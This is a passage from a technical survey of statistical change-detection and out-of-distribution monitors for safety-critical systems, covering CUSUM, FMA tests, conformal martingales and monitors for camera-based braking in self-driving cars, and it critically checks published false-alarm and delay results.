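### Equal mean delay, different risks

The following table compares three detectors on a fault of 3.4 standard deviations in the landing example. The figures come from standard formulas, with CUSUM tuned to the size of the fault. An alarm on the first faulty reading counts as a delay of 1 s.

| Detector | Chance of a false alarm in 150 s | Mean delay | Chance of missing the 6 s deadline |
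|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on single readings (3.85 standard deviations) | 0.9% | 3 s | 9% |
| CUSUM | 0.002% | 3 s | 0.45% |
| FMA | 0.002% | 4.2 s | at most 0.07% |

The single-reading threshold has the same mean delay as CUSUM but misses the deadline 20 times as often. It doesn't use earlier readings, so after six seconds without an alarm it is no more likely to detect the fault on the next reading than it was at the start.

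CUSUM is more than a second faster than the FMA test on average, but it misses the deadline about six times as often, with a miss rate above the permitted 0.08%. It is optimal for mean delay, but it gains time on faults that both detectors catch before the deadline, which does not help meet the landing requirement.

Simulations of satellite signals gave the same ranking. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues ran a million trials with a six-second limit. At the same false-alarm probability, the FMA test missed fewer changes than CUSUM, a window-limited CUSUM or a single-reading threshold.

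However, nobody has proved that the FMA test is the best possible detector for this criterion. Guépié and colleagues optimised a bound within one family of tests. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) gives an exact optimum for a slightly different problem, in which the designer fixes the MTFA and maximises an average probability of success. The optimal rule combines the evidence for every possible change-point in the last L observations, and its threshold depends on the recent readings. Sometimes waiting for one more reading is better, because the evidence collected so far will still count. The paper also shows that a fixed threshold is close to optimal when L is much longer than log(MTFA)/D, the mean delay in the first-order law. The extra complexity of a varying threshold may therefore be worthwhile when the deadline is tight.

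The FMA test also seems sensitive to any difference between the window length and the duration of the change, as *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes. If a disturbance lasts only two of the window's six seconds, the other four add noise to the sum.

### From broken parts to unfamiliar scenes

On city streets, satellite positions are often wrong even when no equipment has failed, because signals bounce off buildings and arrive late, an effect called multipath. An aircraft receiver can often find a bad signal by comparing several satellites, but city buildings block some satellites and may distort the signals from several others at once. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues therefore monitored properties of the signals themselves, such as their strength relative to noise. In one numerical example, the FMA test kept the probability of a late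 alarm below 0.07%, but only with a permitted false-alarm probability of 10% per minute, or about one false alarm every ten minutes. That is far too many for a car that brakes at each one.

The car industry's counterpart to the time-to-alert is the fault tolerant time interval of ISO 26262, within which a safety mechanism must detect a fault and react to it. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out that the standard requires engineers to determine the interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but in current practice they judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins, so the deadline may be less certain than its value in milliseconds suggests.

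An unfamiliar scene does not fit this framework well. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system works when nothing is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as in the rain example.

A deadline still applies to such a scene, but engineers know less about it than about a broken part. They can list the ways a sensor fails and calculate a signature for each, but nobody can list every unfamiliar scene. Nikiforov's version of the FMA test for changes of unknown shape adds up the squares of the last L readings. It therefore responds to deviations in any direction, which makes it less sensitive. Calculated from his formulas, the smallest constant fault that the test reliably catches in the landing example rises from 3.4 to about 3.8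 standard deviations.

Justified alarms are also harder to define for novelty scores than for sensor faults. A sensor fault matters once it pushes the output error past a set limit, and engineers can calculate how large the fault must be to do that. A novelty score has no fixed relation to the network's error. A strange billboard may raise the score without affecting the steering, and an alarm for it would be false by the standard of *Reliable detection of faults in measurement systems*.

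As in the braking example, the time available also varies with the situation. With a fixed deadline short enough for the worst case, like the interval in ISO 26262, a monitor would need more evidence per frame than many shifts provide.

Suppose the 38 camera frames available in the braking example are independent, the shift raises the novelty score by one standard deviation, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour's drive. The first-order law gives a mean delay of about 32 frames, within the deadline. By the bound above, however, the FMA test could still miss the deadline in up to 15% of cases. The shift would have to be about 1.35 standard deviations to meet the aviation limit of 8 misses in 10,000. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the bound rises to 98%.

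## 2003 to 2020: from online statistical tests to alarms on camera images

CUSUM and the aviation tests need the probability distribution of normal data. Engineers can calculate it for the residuals of a Kalman filter, but no formula gives it for the novelty scores of camera images, which depend on the network that computes them and on the streets in its training data. A method from 2003 works without the distribution because it uses only the rank of each score among the scores of normal data.

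### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value is the share of calibration examples, which are normal data kept out of training, that are at least as strange as the new example. Suppose a designer has novelty scores for 1,000 calibration images. If 300 of them score at least as high as a new camera image, the new image has a p-value of 0.3 and is unremarkable. If only 10 do, its p-value is 0.01.

The method assumes that normal data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. Independent draws from any single distribution meet this condition. The newest score is then equally likely to take any rank, so its p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A badly chosen novelty score may fail to reveal a shift, but it does not cause extra false alarms.

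*Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) describes a running test of whether data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The test gives each new example a p-value by ranking it among all the examples so far, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, as *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) explains. A run of small p-values is therefore evidence of a change.

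### Betting against exchangeability

The test measures that evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds that the next p-value will be small. After n observations the gambler's total is

M_n = εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εp_n^(ε−1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. This is the power martingale. The odds are fair because εp^(ε−1) has an average of exactly 1 when p is uniform, which makes the total a martingale on exchangeable data.

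With ε = 0.5, each observation multiplies the total by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three consecutive frames with a p-value of 0.01 raise the total from 1 to 125.

On exchangeable data, the probability that the total ever reaches C is at most 1/C (Ville's inequality, or Doob's bound). A gambler who stops on reaching C still has an average total of at most 1, so at most 1/C of runs can reach C. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, which is a much stronger guarantee than a minimum MTFA.

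The calculation is closely related to CUSUM. Each factor εp^(ε−1) is a likelihood ratio g/f for p-values instead of raw scores, because εp^(ε−1) is a probability density and the uniform density is 1. The designer no longer needs to know f, but the choice of ε is still a guess about g. The simple mixture martingale removes that guess by averaging the total over all values of ε.

Both martingales grow only when small p-values are common. Thick fog, for example, might leave a plain grey image that a network reconstructs unusually well, and the p-values would then be large. Fedorova and colleagues' plug-in martingale estimates the distribution of the p-values so far and bets on whatever pattern it finds, but the estimate takes time to become accurate. On 9,298 handwritten digits from US mail, which are not exchangeable in their original order, the plug-in martingale ended at 3.9 × 10⁸ and the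 simple mixture at 2.0 × 10¹⁰. After the digits were shuffled, which makes them exchangeable, both ended at about 0.01.

### Why normal driving delays the alarm

The fall to 0.01 is typical, because the gambler keeps placing bets that lose on normal data. The average total stays at 1 only because extremely rare runs reach enormous totals. On uniform p-values, the logarithm of each factor averages log ε + 1 − ε, or −0.193 for ε = 0.5, so a typical total halves every 3.6 frames. At 20 frames a second, it falls to about 10⁻¹⁰¹ in one minute. After a shift, the monitor has to make up this loss before it can raise an alarm.

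Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes the remedy, which is to apply Page's restarts to the martingale. The monitor raises an alarm when the total has grown by a factor of c since any earlier moment. It only has to store one number,

γ_n = max(γ_{n−1}, 1) × εp_n^(ε−1).

The logarithm of γ follows the CUSUM recursion, with the reset just before each new observation. A similar restarted version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure sums the growth since each earlier moment instead of taking the largest value.

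Restarts weaken the guarantee because a false alarm will eventually occur. Vovk proves that with a threshold of c, the mean time to false alarm (MTFA) is at least c observations. At 20 frames per second, a threshold of 100 guarantees an MTFA of only 5 s, and guaranteeing an MTFA of one hour requires a threshold of 72,000. The table shows the delay for ε = 0.5 if every frame after the shift has a p-value of 0.01.

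| Normal driving before the shift | Martingale without restarts, threshold 100 | CUSUM version, threshold 72,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 frames (0.15 s) | 7 frames (0.35 s) |
| 1 minute | 147 frames (7 s) | at most 7 frames (0.35 s) |
| 1 hour | 8,640 frames (7 min) | at most 7 frames (0.35 s) |

More cautious bets reduce the loss but do not prevent it. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues simulated a gambler who never risks more than half the total on one observation. After a million normal observations, the median total was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. In their comparison, a CUSUM version became the better choice after about 900 observations, or 45 s of video at 20 frames a second.

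To test how much the novelty score matters, they also trained prediction algorithms on white wines, ran the monitors on 1,000 more white wines, and then switched to red. The median delay was 29 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training example, and 55 when it was a neural network's prediction error. With the worst score, the absolute error of another algorithm, it was about 720. For each score, the versions with and without restarts had almost the same delay, because the change came after only 1,000 normal observations. Improving the score may therefore reduce the delay of a car's monitor more than improving the test.

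In some of these runs, the martingale stopped growing long after the change. Each new wine joined the group that later wines were ranked against, so red wines gradually came to count as normal. A monitor with a fixed calibration set avoids this, but its p-values are not exactly independent because they all depend on the same examples.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents such tests as a way to detect distribution shift after a learning algorithm is deployed.

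### The braking monitor

A car must also compute its novelty score before the next camera frame arrives. Finding the nearest training images, a common method in earlier work, is too slow for this. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, found that it took about 2 s per image with 8,160 stored images, during which another 40 frames arrive.

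In their 2020 study of the simulated emergency-braking system, Cai and Koutsoukos therefore trained neural networks to compute the scores. They used the same 8,160 light-rain images that had trained the distance estimator, and another 2,040 images as the calibration set.

The first score comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. The monitor draws N random samples from that distribution and reconstructs an image from each. The squared difference between each reconstruction and the camera image is a novelty score, so a single frame yields N p-values. The monitor combines them into a simple mixture martingale M and then adds up the results over successive frames:

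S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M − δ).

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ keeps the sum from growing in normal conditions.

The second score comes from deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network to map normal images close to a central point. The score is an image's squared distance from that point after mapping. Each frame yields only one p-value, so the monitor computes M from the last N frames and raises an alarm when log M exceeds τ. This window has a similar effect to a restart, because losses from more than N frames ago no longer count.

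Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes in which the rain began to increase between frames 10 and 30 and stopped increasing between frames 90 and 110. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 episodes and exceeded it in the other 92. Every version of the monitor detected all 92 shifts.

| Score | N | Other settings | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 17.9 frames (0.90 s) |
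| VAE | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 19.8 frames (0.99 s) |
| VAE | 10 | δ = 6, τ = 156 | 0 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) |
| VAE | 10 | δ = 10, τ = 106 | 0 | 19.3 frames (0.97 s) |
| VAE | 20 | δ = 16, τ = 250 | 2 | 17.6 frames (0.88 s) |
| VAE | 20 | δ = 18, τ = 240 | 0 | 18.5 frames (0.92 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | τ = 8 | 2 | 15.1 frames (0.76 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | τ = 9 | 1 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) |
| SVDD | 10 | τ = 12 | 1 | 14.4 frames (0.72 s) |
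| SVDD | 10 | τ = 14 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| SVDD | 20 | τ = 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) |
| SVDD | 20 | τ = 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

With the SVDD score, the longest window gave the shortest delay. Among the settings without false alarms, lengthening the window from 10 frames to 20 cut the average delay from 17.8 frames to 13.3. This fits the theory of window-limited tests, in which a longer window can detect a smaller shift, and so can detect a gradual shift earlier, while it is still small. With the VAE score, the number of samples, N, made little difference because the extra samples all come from the same image and add little new evidence.

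Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a self-driving controller on simulated roads with painted lines meant to mislead it. The monitor flagged all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the controller handled the unfamiliar images, so braking would have been unnecessary. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether a monitor could distinguish the two cases from the images alone.

### Checking the false-alarm claims

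Cai and Koutsoukos describe their method as having a well-calibrated false-alarm rate, but conformal theory does not guarantee this for their alarms, which depend on martingales built from many p-values. The guarantee holds for a threshold on a single p-value, if the data are exchangeable.

For the VAE, the N p-values of a frame are N measurements of the same image. If a normal image is stranger than 95% of the calibration images and its ten reconstructions are about equally good, all ten p-values are close to 0.05. A single p-value of 0.05 would raise the simple mixture to 1.8, but ten raise it to about 2,100. If the p-values were independent, at most one normal image in 2,100 would produce a value that high, but here about one in 20 does. The 2020 paper treats the p-values as independent and uniform, and the 2022 version acknowledges that they are neither. In practice, δ and τ, both set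 by trial and error, keep false alarms down.

With SVDD, a 20-frame window and a threshold of 16, M has to reach e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, to trigger an alarm. If each normal episode had 140 frames, like the one plotted, the 108 episodes contained about 15,000 frames. For exchangeable frames, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 1 in 590, yet one occurred. The likely reason is that consecutive frames are too similar to be exchangeable.

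Cai and Koutsoukos chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames. They do not derive that limit from the car's stopping distance. They also describe no separate episodes for the search, so the results may look better than they would on new runs. The range of good thresholds was narrow. With a 10-frame SVDD window, a threshold of 12 gave one false alarm and 14 gave none. In the 2022 paper, a threshold of 15 missed one of the 92 shifts.

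The false-alarm counts also cover only the 108 normal episodes, so they would leave out any alarm the monitor raised in the other 92 while the rain was still light.

### Checking the delays

Part of the measured delay came from how slowly the rain grew. The SVDD monitor with a 10-frame window and a threshold of 14 took an average of 17.8 frames to raise an alarm. By the published formula, it would have taken about five if heavy rain had begun all at once and every image had a p-value of 1/2,040, the smallest above zero with this calibration set. In the simulation, the rain increases by only 2 to 9 units over 18 frames, so the images were slightly outside the training range at the time of a typical alarm. A faster increase would probably shorten the delay, but it would also leave the car less time to react.

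Measuring delays from the edge of the training range may also overstate how late the alarms are. In the 2022 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos note that the error in the estimated distance is still very small just after the rain passes 20. The alarm has to come before the error becomes dangerous, but they do not report how long that takes.

In the plotted shifted run, the rain level passes 20 after two seconds, when the car has, by a rough estimate, 1.5 s left before it must brake hard. An average detection delay of 0.6 to 1.0 s would leave at least 0.5 s to spare. If the rain level passes 20 after four seconds, the car has only about 1.1 s left by a similar estimate, and the delay at the slower detector settings would take up almost all of that time. Individual alarms may have come later, since the tables give only averages.

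The experiment could not show whether the alarms would prevent crashes, because Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each run at the first alarm, without braking the car or handing control to a fallback. They let the shifted run that they plot continue past the alarm so that the plot would show how the signals develop, and that run ends in a collision.

The 20-sample VAE monitor takes 75 ms per image, longer than the 50 ms between frames, so computing time adds to its delay. Both papers nevertheless describe the run times as much shorter than the frame interval. A monitor that processed every frame in order would fall 25 ms further behind with each one and would be a second late after two seconds of driving. If it skipped frames to keep up, it would process only two out of three, and processing 18 frames would take about 1.35 s instead of 0.9 s. In 2022 the same version took 65 ms, which was still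 too long. The 10-sample version took 31 to 37 ms, which was fast enough.

### Real driving data and other scores

The 2022 paper also tests the monitors on recordings from a Ford research vehicle, made at seven frames a second. The networks were trained on a single drive in cloudy weather, on a freeway and over bridges. The test used 50 normal and 50 shifted episodes of 20 s each. The shifted episodes came from a sunny drive through residential streets, so the shift was present from the first frame.

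The basic monitors raised no false alarms, but the normal episodes total less than 17 minutes, so the true rate could be as high as one false alarm every five or six minutes. Three of the settings each missed one of the 50 shifted episodes. Delays averaged 10 to 14 frames, which is fewer than in most of the simulator results but amounts to 1.4 to 1.9 s at seven frames a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 to 27 m in that time. A gradual onset can't explain the delay here, so the individual images must have provided fairly weak evidence.

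The 2022 paper also presents a method meant to reduce alarms about harmless details, such as the speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed badly. The method weights each pixel by a saliency map, an estimate of how much that pixel affects the controller's output. A badly reconstructed sign then counts for little if the distance estimate does not depend on it. In the braking simulation, the maps lengthened the VAE monitor's average delay by about four frames, or 0.2 s, and the SVDD monitor's by about one frame or less. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the later alarms match the growth of the distance error better. This is plausible, but they still measure the delay from the moment the rain leaves the training range, which does not test the idea.

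Other researchers at Vanderbilt University, with colleagues in Singapore, replaced reconstruction error with a score based on the latent space, the short list of numbers into which the network compresses each image. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) point out that reconstruction error is less reliable for images near the edge of the training data. A gradual shift starts with such images. They train the network so that some of the numbers in the latent space respond mainly to one feature, such as rain or brightness.

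Knowing the cause can help the car choose a fallback. In one of their simulations, a steering network drove into a side wall in rain heavier than any in its training data. A monitor that identified rain as the cause could have switched to a controller that uses radar or lidar (laser ranging) instead of the camera. They also separate two questions that a single novelty score can mix: whether an image is unlike the training data, and whether it differs from the images just before it. For example, a sudden change from one familiar scene to another is a change-point but not an OOD input.

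*Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, a work-in-progress paper by Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, reports a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 86.3% for this approach. The team computed a martingale over the last 20 frames and fed it into a CUSUM. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, and recall the share of OOD cases that the monitor detects, but the team's 2021 paper swaps the two formulas. If the earlier paper did the same, almost 14% of its alarms were false, rather than almost 14% of OOD cases going undetected.

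Using only 9 of the 30 latent numbers cut the time per detection from 88 to 74 ms. The simulation then ran at 14 frames a second, so the 20-frame window covered 1.4 s. A strong shift can trigger the alarm before the window is full, but the paper does not report an average delay from the change to the alarm.

The Vanderbilt researchers also tried the method on airport images from Boeing. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes a monitor trained on images of aircraft and ground vehicles and tested on whether it flagged images of people as unfamiliar. It combined the two earlier scores by feeding several VAE reconstructions of each image into an SVDD network. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, which means that the monitor scored a random image of a person as more unusual than a random familiar image about 85% of the time. The test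 used separate images rather than video, so the monitor could not gather evidence over successive frames, and the test did not measure detection delay.

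## From 2021: correlated frames and false-alarm guarantees

Each frame from a car's camera closely resembles the one before. If an odd but harmless object, such as an unusual billboard, gives one frame a small p-value, it does the same to the frames that follow. Suppose frames showing the billboard are stranger than 95% of the calibration images, so each has a p-value of 0.05. With the restarted power martingale and ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the running total by 2.2, and the total passes the hourly threshold of 72,000 after 14 frames, or 0.7 s. One normal image in 20 is at least this strange, so false alarms would come far more often than once an hour.

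Each p-value is correct for its own frame, but the frames are not exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives an example from weather forecasting. If a test period begins just after a rare heat spike, the next day is likely to be hot too, so its forecast error is not a random draw from the errors on milder days.

### How much evidence correlated frames hold

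Suppose that neighbouring novelty scores have a correlation ρ of 0.9, and that the correlation decays geometrically, to 0.81 for scores two frames apart and 0.73 for scores three frames apart. If each score has variance σ², the average of n scores has variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], summed over k = 1, …, n − 1.

For ten frames the bracket equals 7.3, so the ten together provide about as much evidence on the mean as 10/7.3, or 1.4, independent frames. As the number of frames grows, the bracket approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 19, and it takes 19 more frames to add the evidence of one independent frame. A faster camera hardly helps, because frames closer together in time are more alike.

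A designer who overlooks the correlation will set the threshold too low. Suppose a monitor averages the scores of ten frames, and the designer accepts a false alarm in one window in 1,000. For independent frames, the threshold is 0.98 standard deviations of a single score. With a correlation of 0.9, one normal window in eight exceeds that threshold. Restoring the intended rate requires raising it to 2.64. After a shift of one standard deviation, only 3% of fully shifted windows would then trigger an alarm, compared with 53% if the frames were independent.

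CUSUM has the same problem. With independent frames and one false alarm an hour, it detects a shift of one standard deviation in about a second. If the designer raises the threshold to keep that rate on the correlated frames, the mean delay grows to more than ten seconds by a rough estimate, while the car in the braking example has only 1.9 s.

### Treating a window as one observation

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) makes one decision for each window of 16 frames, so the frames within a window no longer have to be independent of each other.

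1. A neural network trains on windows of normal driving that have undergone one of five temporal transformations: playing at double speed, shuffling the frames, reversing them, reversing only the second half, or no change. It learns to identify which one.
2. For a new window, the monitor picks a transformation at random, applies it and asks the network to identify it. The network's prediction error is the novelty score, because a network that knows how normal driving looks when reversed or shuffled should do worse on unfamiliar footage.
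3. The monitor compares this score with the scores of calibration windows to obtain a conformal p-value.
4. It repeats the last two steps n times, usually 20 in the driving tests, and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. If t is their product, the combined value is t × Σ (−log t)ⁱ/i!, summed over i = 0, …, n − 1. The monitor raises an alarm if this is below ε.

Fisher's method rewards agreement between the p-values. Two p-values of 0.1, for example, combine to 0.056.

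The score depends on the order of the frames, so the method can detect a camera that has frozen on one image. Each frame of such footage looks normal on its own, and two earlier monitors that score frames separately performed poorly on it in tests by Kaur and colleagues.

The stated guarantee is that a normal window causes a false alarm with probability at most ε. It requires the new window and the calibration windows to be independent draws from the same distribution. Kaur and colleagues therefore take only one calibration window from each recorded drive, much as some aviation researchers sample one image per flight. This approach needs many recordings. Their simulator study had 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be lower than 1/14.

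The proof also treats the n p-values as independent, although they all come from the same window. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor has the same weakness. In the extreme case, where all 20 p-values in a window are equal, 5% of normal windows would have every p-value at 0.05 or below, and Fisher's method would combine these into a p-value of less than one in a billion.

The measured false-alarm rates were much better than in this extreme case. With five p-values per window, the average rate roughly matched ε for ε from 0.05 to 0.5. To get that match, Kaur and colleagues used about 862 calibration windows from 34 drives, but these windows overlapped and were not independent. With 14 independent windows, the rate was far below ε. They did not test the much smaller values of ε that a car would need.

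### CODiT's test results

For the weather tests, Kaur and colleagues took 27 clear-day drives from the CARLA simulator and used image-editing software to add gradually increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness. They set each monitor to accept 95% of normal windows and measured delay as the number of windows from the first OOD window to the first detection. The table gives the average delays for CODiT and three earlier monitors, one of which uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames.

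| Shift | VAE reconstruction | VAE latent space | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.05 windows | 19.65 | 5.37 | 0 |
| Snow | not available | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 72.80 | 4.07 | 85.4 | 1.41 |

In rain, the average detection delay was 0.15 windows for CODiT and 5.33 for the optical-flow monitor. These delays are very short, but all the monitors flagged 5% of normal windows. If a new window begins with every frame at 20 frames a second, that is one false flag a second on average.

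The delays also leave out some of the time needed to fill a window. Kaur and colleagues do not say how many of a window's 16 frames must be shifted for it to count as OOD. If all 16 must be, a delay of zero windows still puts detection 15 frames after the first shifted frame, or 0.75 s at 20 frames a second.

The comparison with the earlier monitors may not hold for other scenes. The VAE reconstruction monitor detected every excessive-rain episode in Cai and Koutsoukos's experiment, but here it barely distinguished foggy windows from normal ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52 (0.5 is chance).

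CODiT also detected skidding in videos of real cars. Kaur and colleagues trained and calibrated it on 38 videos of cars driving straight, then tested it on 34 more of these and 100 videos of skidding cars. With five p-values per window, the area under the ROC curve was 0.91. It fell to between 0.85 and 0.88 when they used only three transformations.

They also tested the method on walking patterns from 16 healthy people and 27 patients with neurodegenerative diseases. With windows of 16, 18 and 20 points, the areas were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.87, compared with 0.76 for a simpler detector. For patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the 16-point window gave 0.69 and the 18-point window 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the simpler detector. A window that is too short can therefore miss some slow patterns.

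Each p-value takes about 3 ms to compute, so computing 20 one after another takes about 60 ms, which is longer than the 50 ms between frames at 20 frames a second.

### From windows to whole drives

A limit on false alarms per window does little to limit false alarms over a whole drive, which contains thousands of overlapping windows. Kaur and colleagues note that even the limit for a sequence of windows would require a new calibration set for each window, which is too slow in real time, so they reuse the same set.

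*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT to recordings of any length by merging the Fisher values of all their sliding windows into one number. It tests four merging rules, namely the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest value by the number of windows. With suitable correction factors, these rules limit false alarms however strongly the windows depend on one another, so the guarantee applies to the whole recording if each window's own value is valid.

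The delay can range from one frame to many minutes, depending on the rule. Suppose a car has driven normally for 10 s, producing 200 windows with an average Fisher value of 0.5. A severe shift then gives every new window a value of one in a million. The designer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm per recording.

- Bonferroni raises the alarm at the first shifted window. After about eight minutes of normal driving, however, there are so many windows that a value of one in a million is no longer enough.
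- The geometric mean, with its standard correction factor of e, needs 113 shifted windows, or 5.6 s.
- The arithmetic mean, with its correction factor of 2, needs 19,800 shifted windows, or more than 16 minutes, because the 200 normal windows keep the average high.

The guarantee also covers only one decision per recording. A monitor that merged the values again after every frame would have a new chance of a false alarm each time.

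### Spacing observations apart

Another approach is to skip enough observations that the rest are nearly independent. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this can make for networks that forecast the next 96 values of a quantity, with a new forecast at each step. The outcomes used to score two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, so the scores are strongly correlated even if the underlying noise is independent.

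In a simulation, Han and colleagues gave the forecaster the correct model and changed nothing during the run. They ran a conformal martingale without restarts on the scores, with an alarm threshold of 20, which should produce false alarms in at most 5% of runs on average. False alarms occurred in 2 or 3 of the 60 runs when each forecast had its own outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped.

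Keeping only every 96th score separates the outcomes and restores the guarantee exactly, but only if the scorer is fixed and correct. On real records of electricity use, transformer temperatures, weather and road traffic, the martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs when it used every score. Spacing the scores greatly reduced the alarms, but no guarantee applies because these data have other sources of dependence.

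Spacing lengthens the delay because the monitor has to wait for each usable observation. Han and colleagues also tested a spaced detector on the real records after adding a lasting change. It raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs. The median delay was 405 or 501 steps (about four or five usable observations), depending on how soon the outcomes became available. The detector also raised an alarm in 8 of the 45 matching runs without a change.

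For the camera scores with a correlation of 0.9, frames must be 29 apart for the correlation to fall below 0.05. At 20 frames a second, that is one observation every 1.45 s, so a car with 1.9 s to react would get one or two observations.

Even then the guarantee would be only approximate, because a geometrically decaying correlation never reaches zero. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), a paper on estimating when a change occurred, makes the same distinction. Exact guarantees are possible if observations more than a fixed distance apart are independent. For other kinds of dependence, guarantees are generally only approximate or hold in the limit of large samples.

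A monitor can instead keep all its overlapping windows and adjust its threshold for the dependence between their scores. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves a false-alarm bound for CUSUM that allows for this dependence. If the raw observations are independent and each window contains g of them, the bound includes a dependence factor of g. With 16-frame windows, 16 scores would then count for about as much as one independent score. Video frames aren't independent, so they would need a larger factor.

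### Modelling the dependence

A monitor that knows how each score depends on earlier ones can subtract the predictable part, as engineers do with a Kalman filter. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, use an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the last p values. With p = 1, the monitor works with

y_t = x_t − ρx_{t−1},

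where x is the original signal, measured from its normal mean. In normal conditions the y values are independent.

The first observation after a sudden shift is especially informative. If the mean of x rises by δ and ρ is 0.9, the first y value after the change rises by the full δ, because the observation before it was still normal. Later y values rise by only 0.1δ. Evidence grows with the square of the rise, so the first shifted frame provides 100 times as much as each later one. The first provides as much evidence as 5.3 independent frames, and each later frame provides only 1/19 as much as one independent frame. A sudden change, such as mud hitting the lens, may therefore be easier to detect in correlated data than in independent data, but slowly increasing rain produces no such jump in y.

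Fan and colleagues build this pattern into a generalized likelihood ratio test whose average computing time is proportional to the logarithm of the number of observations. They compared it with a version that assumes independence on three telecommunications records of about 800,000 observations each. Both versions had thresholds meant to give a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million observations, so the version that assumes independence needed a much higher threshold. The table shows the average delays for changes that both versions detected.

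| Record | Assuming independence | Modelling the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.29 observations | 1.90 |
| 2 | 5.82 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 41.97 | 6.41 |

The true change-points are unknown, so Fan and colleagues measured each delay from the earlier of the two methods' estimates. The autoregressive version also reported two to five times as many changes, but without the true change-points, nobody can tell how many of the extra ones were real.

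The method needs enough normal data to estimate the model. In simulations with strong correlation and a short training period, it performed worse than the version that ignored the dependence. Fan and colleagues set the threshold by simulating the fitted model and accounting for estimation error, so the false-alarm rate is reliable only if real data follow such a model. Researchers monitoring trajectory predictions have instead described the dependence with a hidden Markov model of the prediction error.

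### Monitoring with e-values

Recent work on dependent data often uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. The value of a conformal martingale on exchangeable data is one example. A monitor can average e-values from several sensors without knowing how the sensors depend on each other, because the average is still an e-value.

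An e-detector applies the idea to a stream. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that, if nothing has changed, the e-detector's average value when an alarm is raised is at most the average time to that alarm. An alarm threshold of A therefore guarantees an MTFA of at least A observations. The guarantee can hold for observations that depend on each other, but only if the designer constructs evidence that meets this condition on dependent data. Han and colleagues used an e-detector in their delay tests and acknowledge that its MTFA guarantee was unjustified because their scores were dependent.

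*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) uses e-values to monitor many streams that may depend on each other and on their own past. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. This suits a network in which some sensors often change, but is less suitable for a single car that rarely meets a shift. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* points out that if no stream ever changes, a detector with a finite MTFA will eventually raise an alarm, and every change it reports will be false.

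### Adjusting the threshold from human labels

All these methods choose the threshold before the monitor receives any OOD inputs. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) instead adjusts it during use. An expert labels every input that the monitor flags, plus a random 20% of those it accepts. The monitor then flags as few inputs as possible while keeping the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal below 5%. Vishwakarma and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, but in this report these errors are missed detections, not false alarms.

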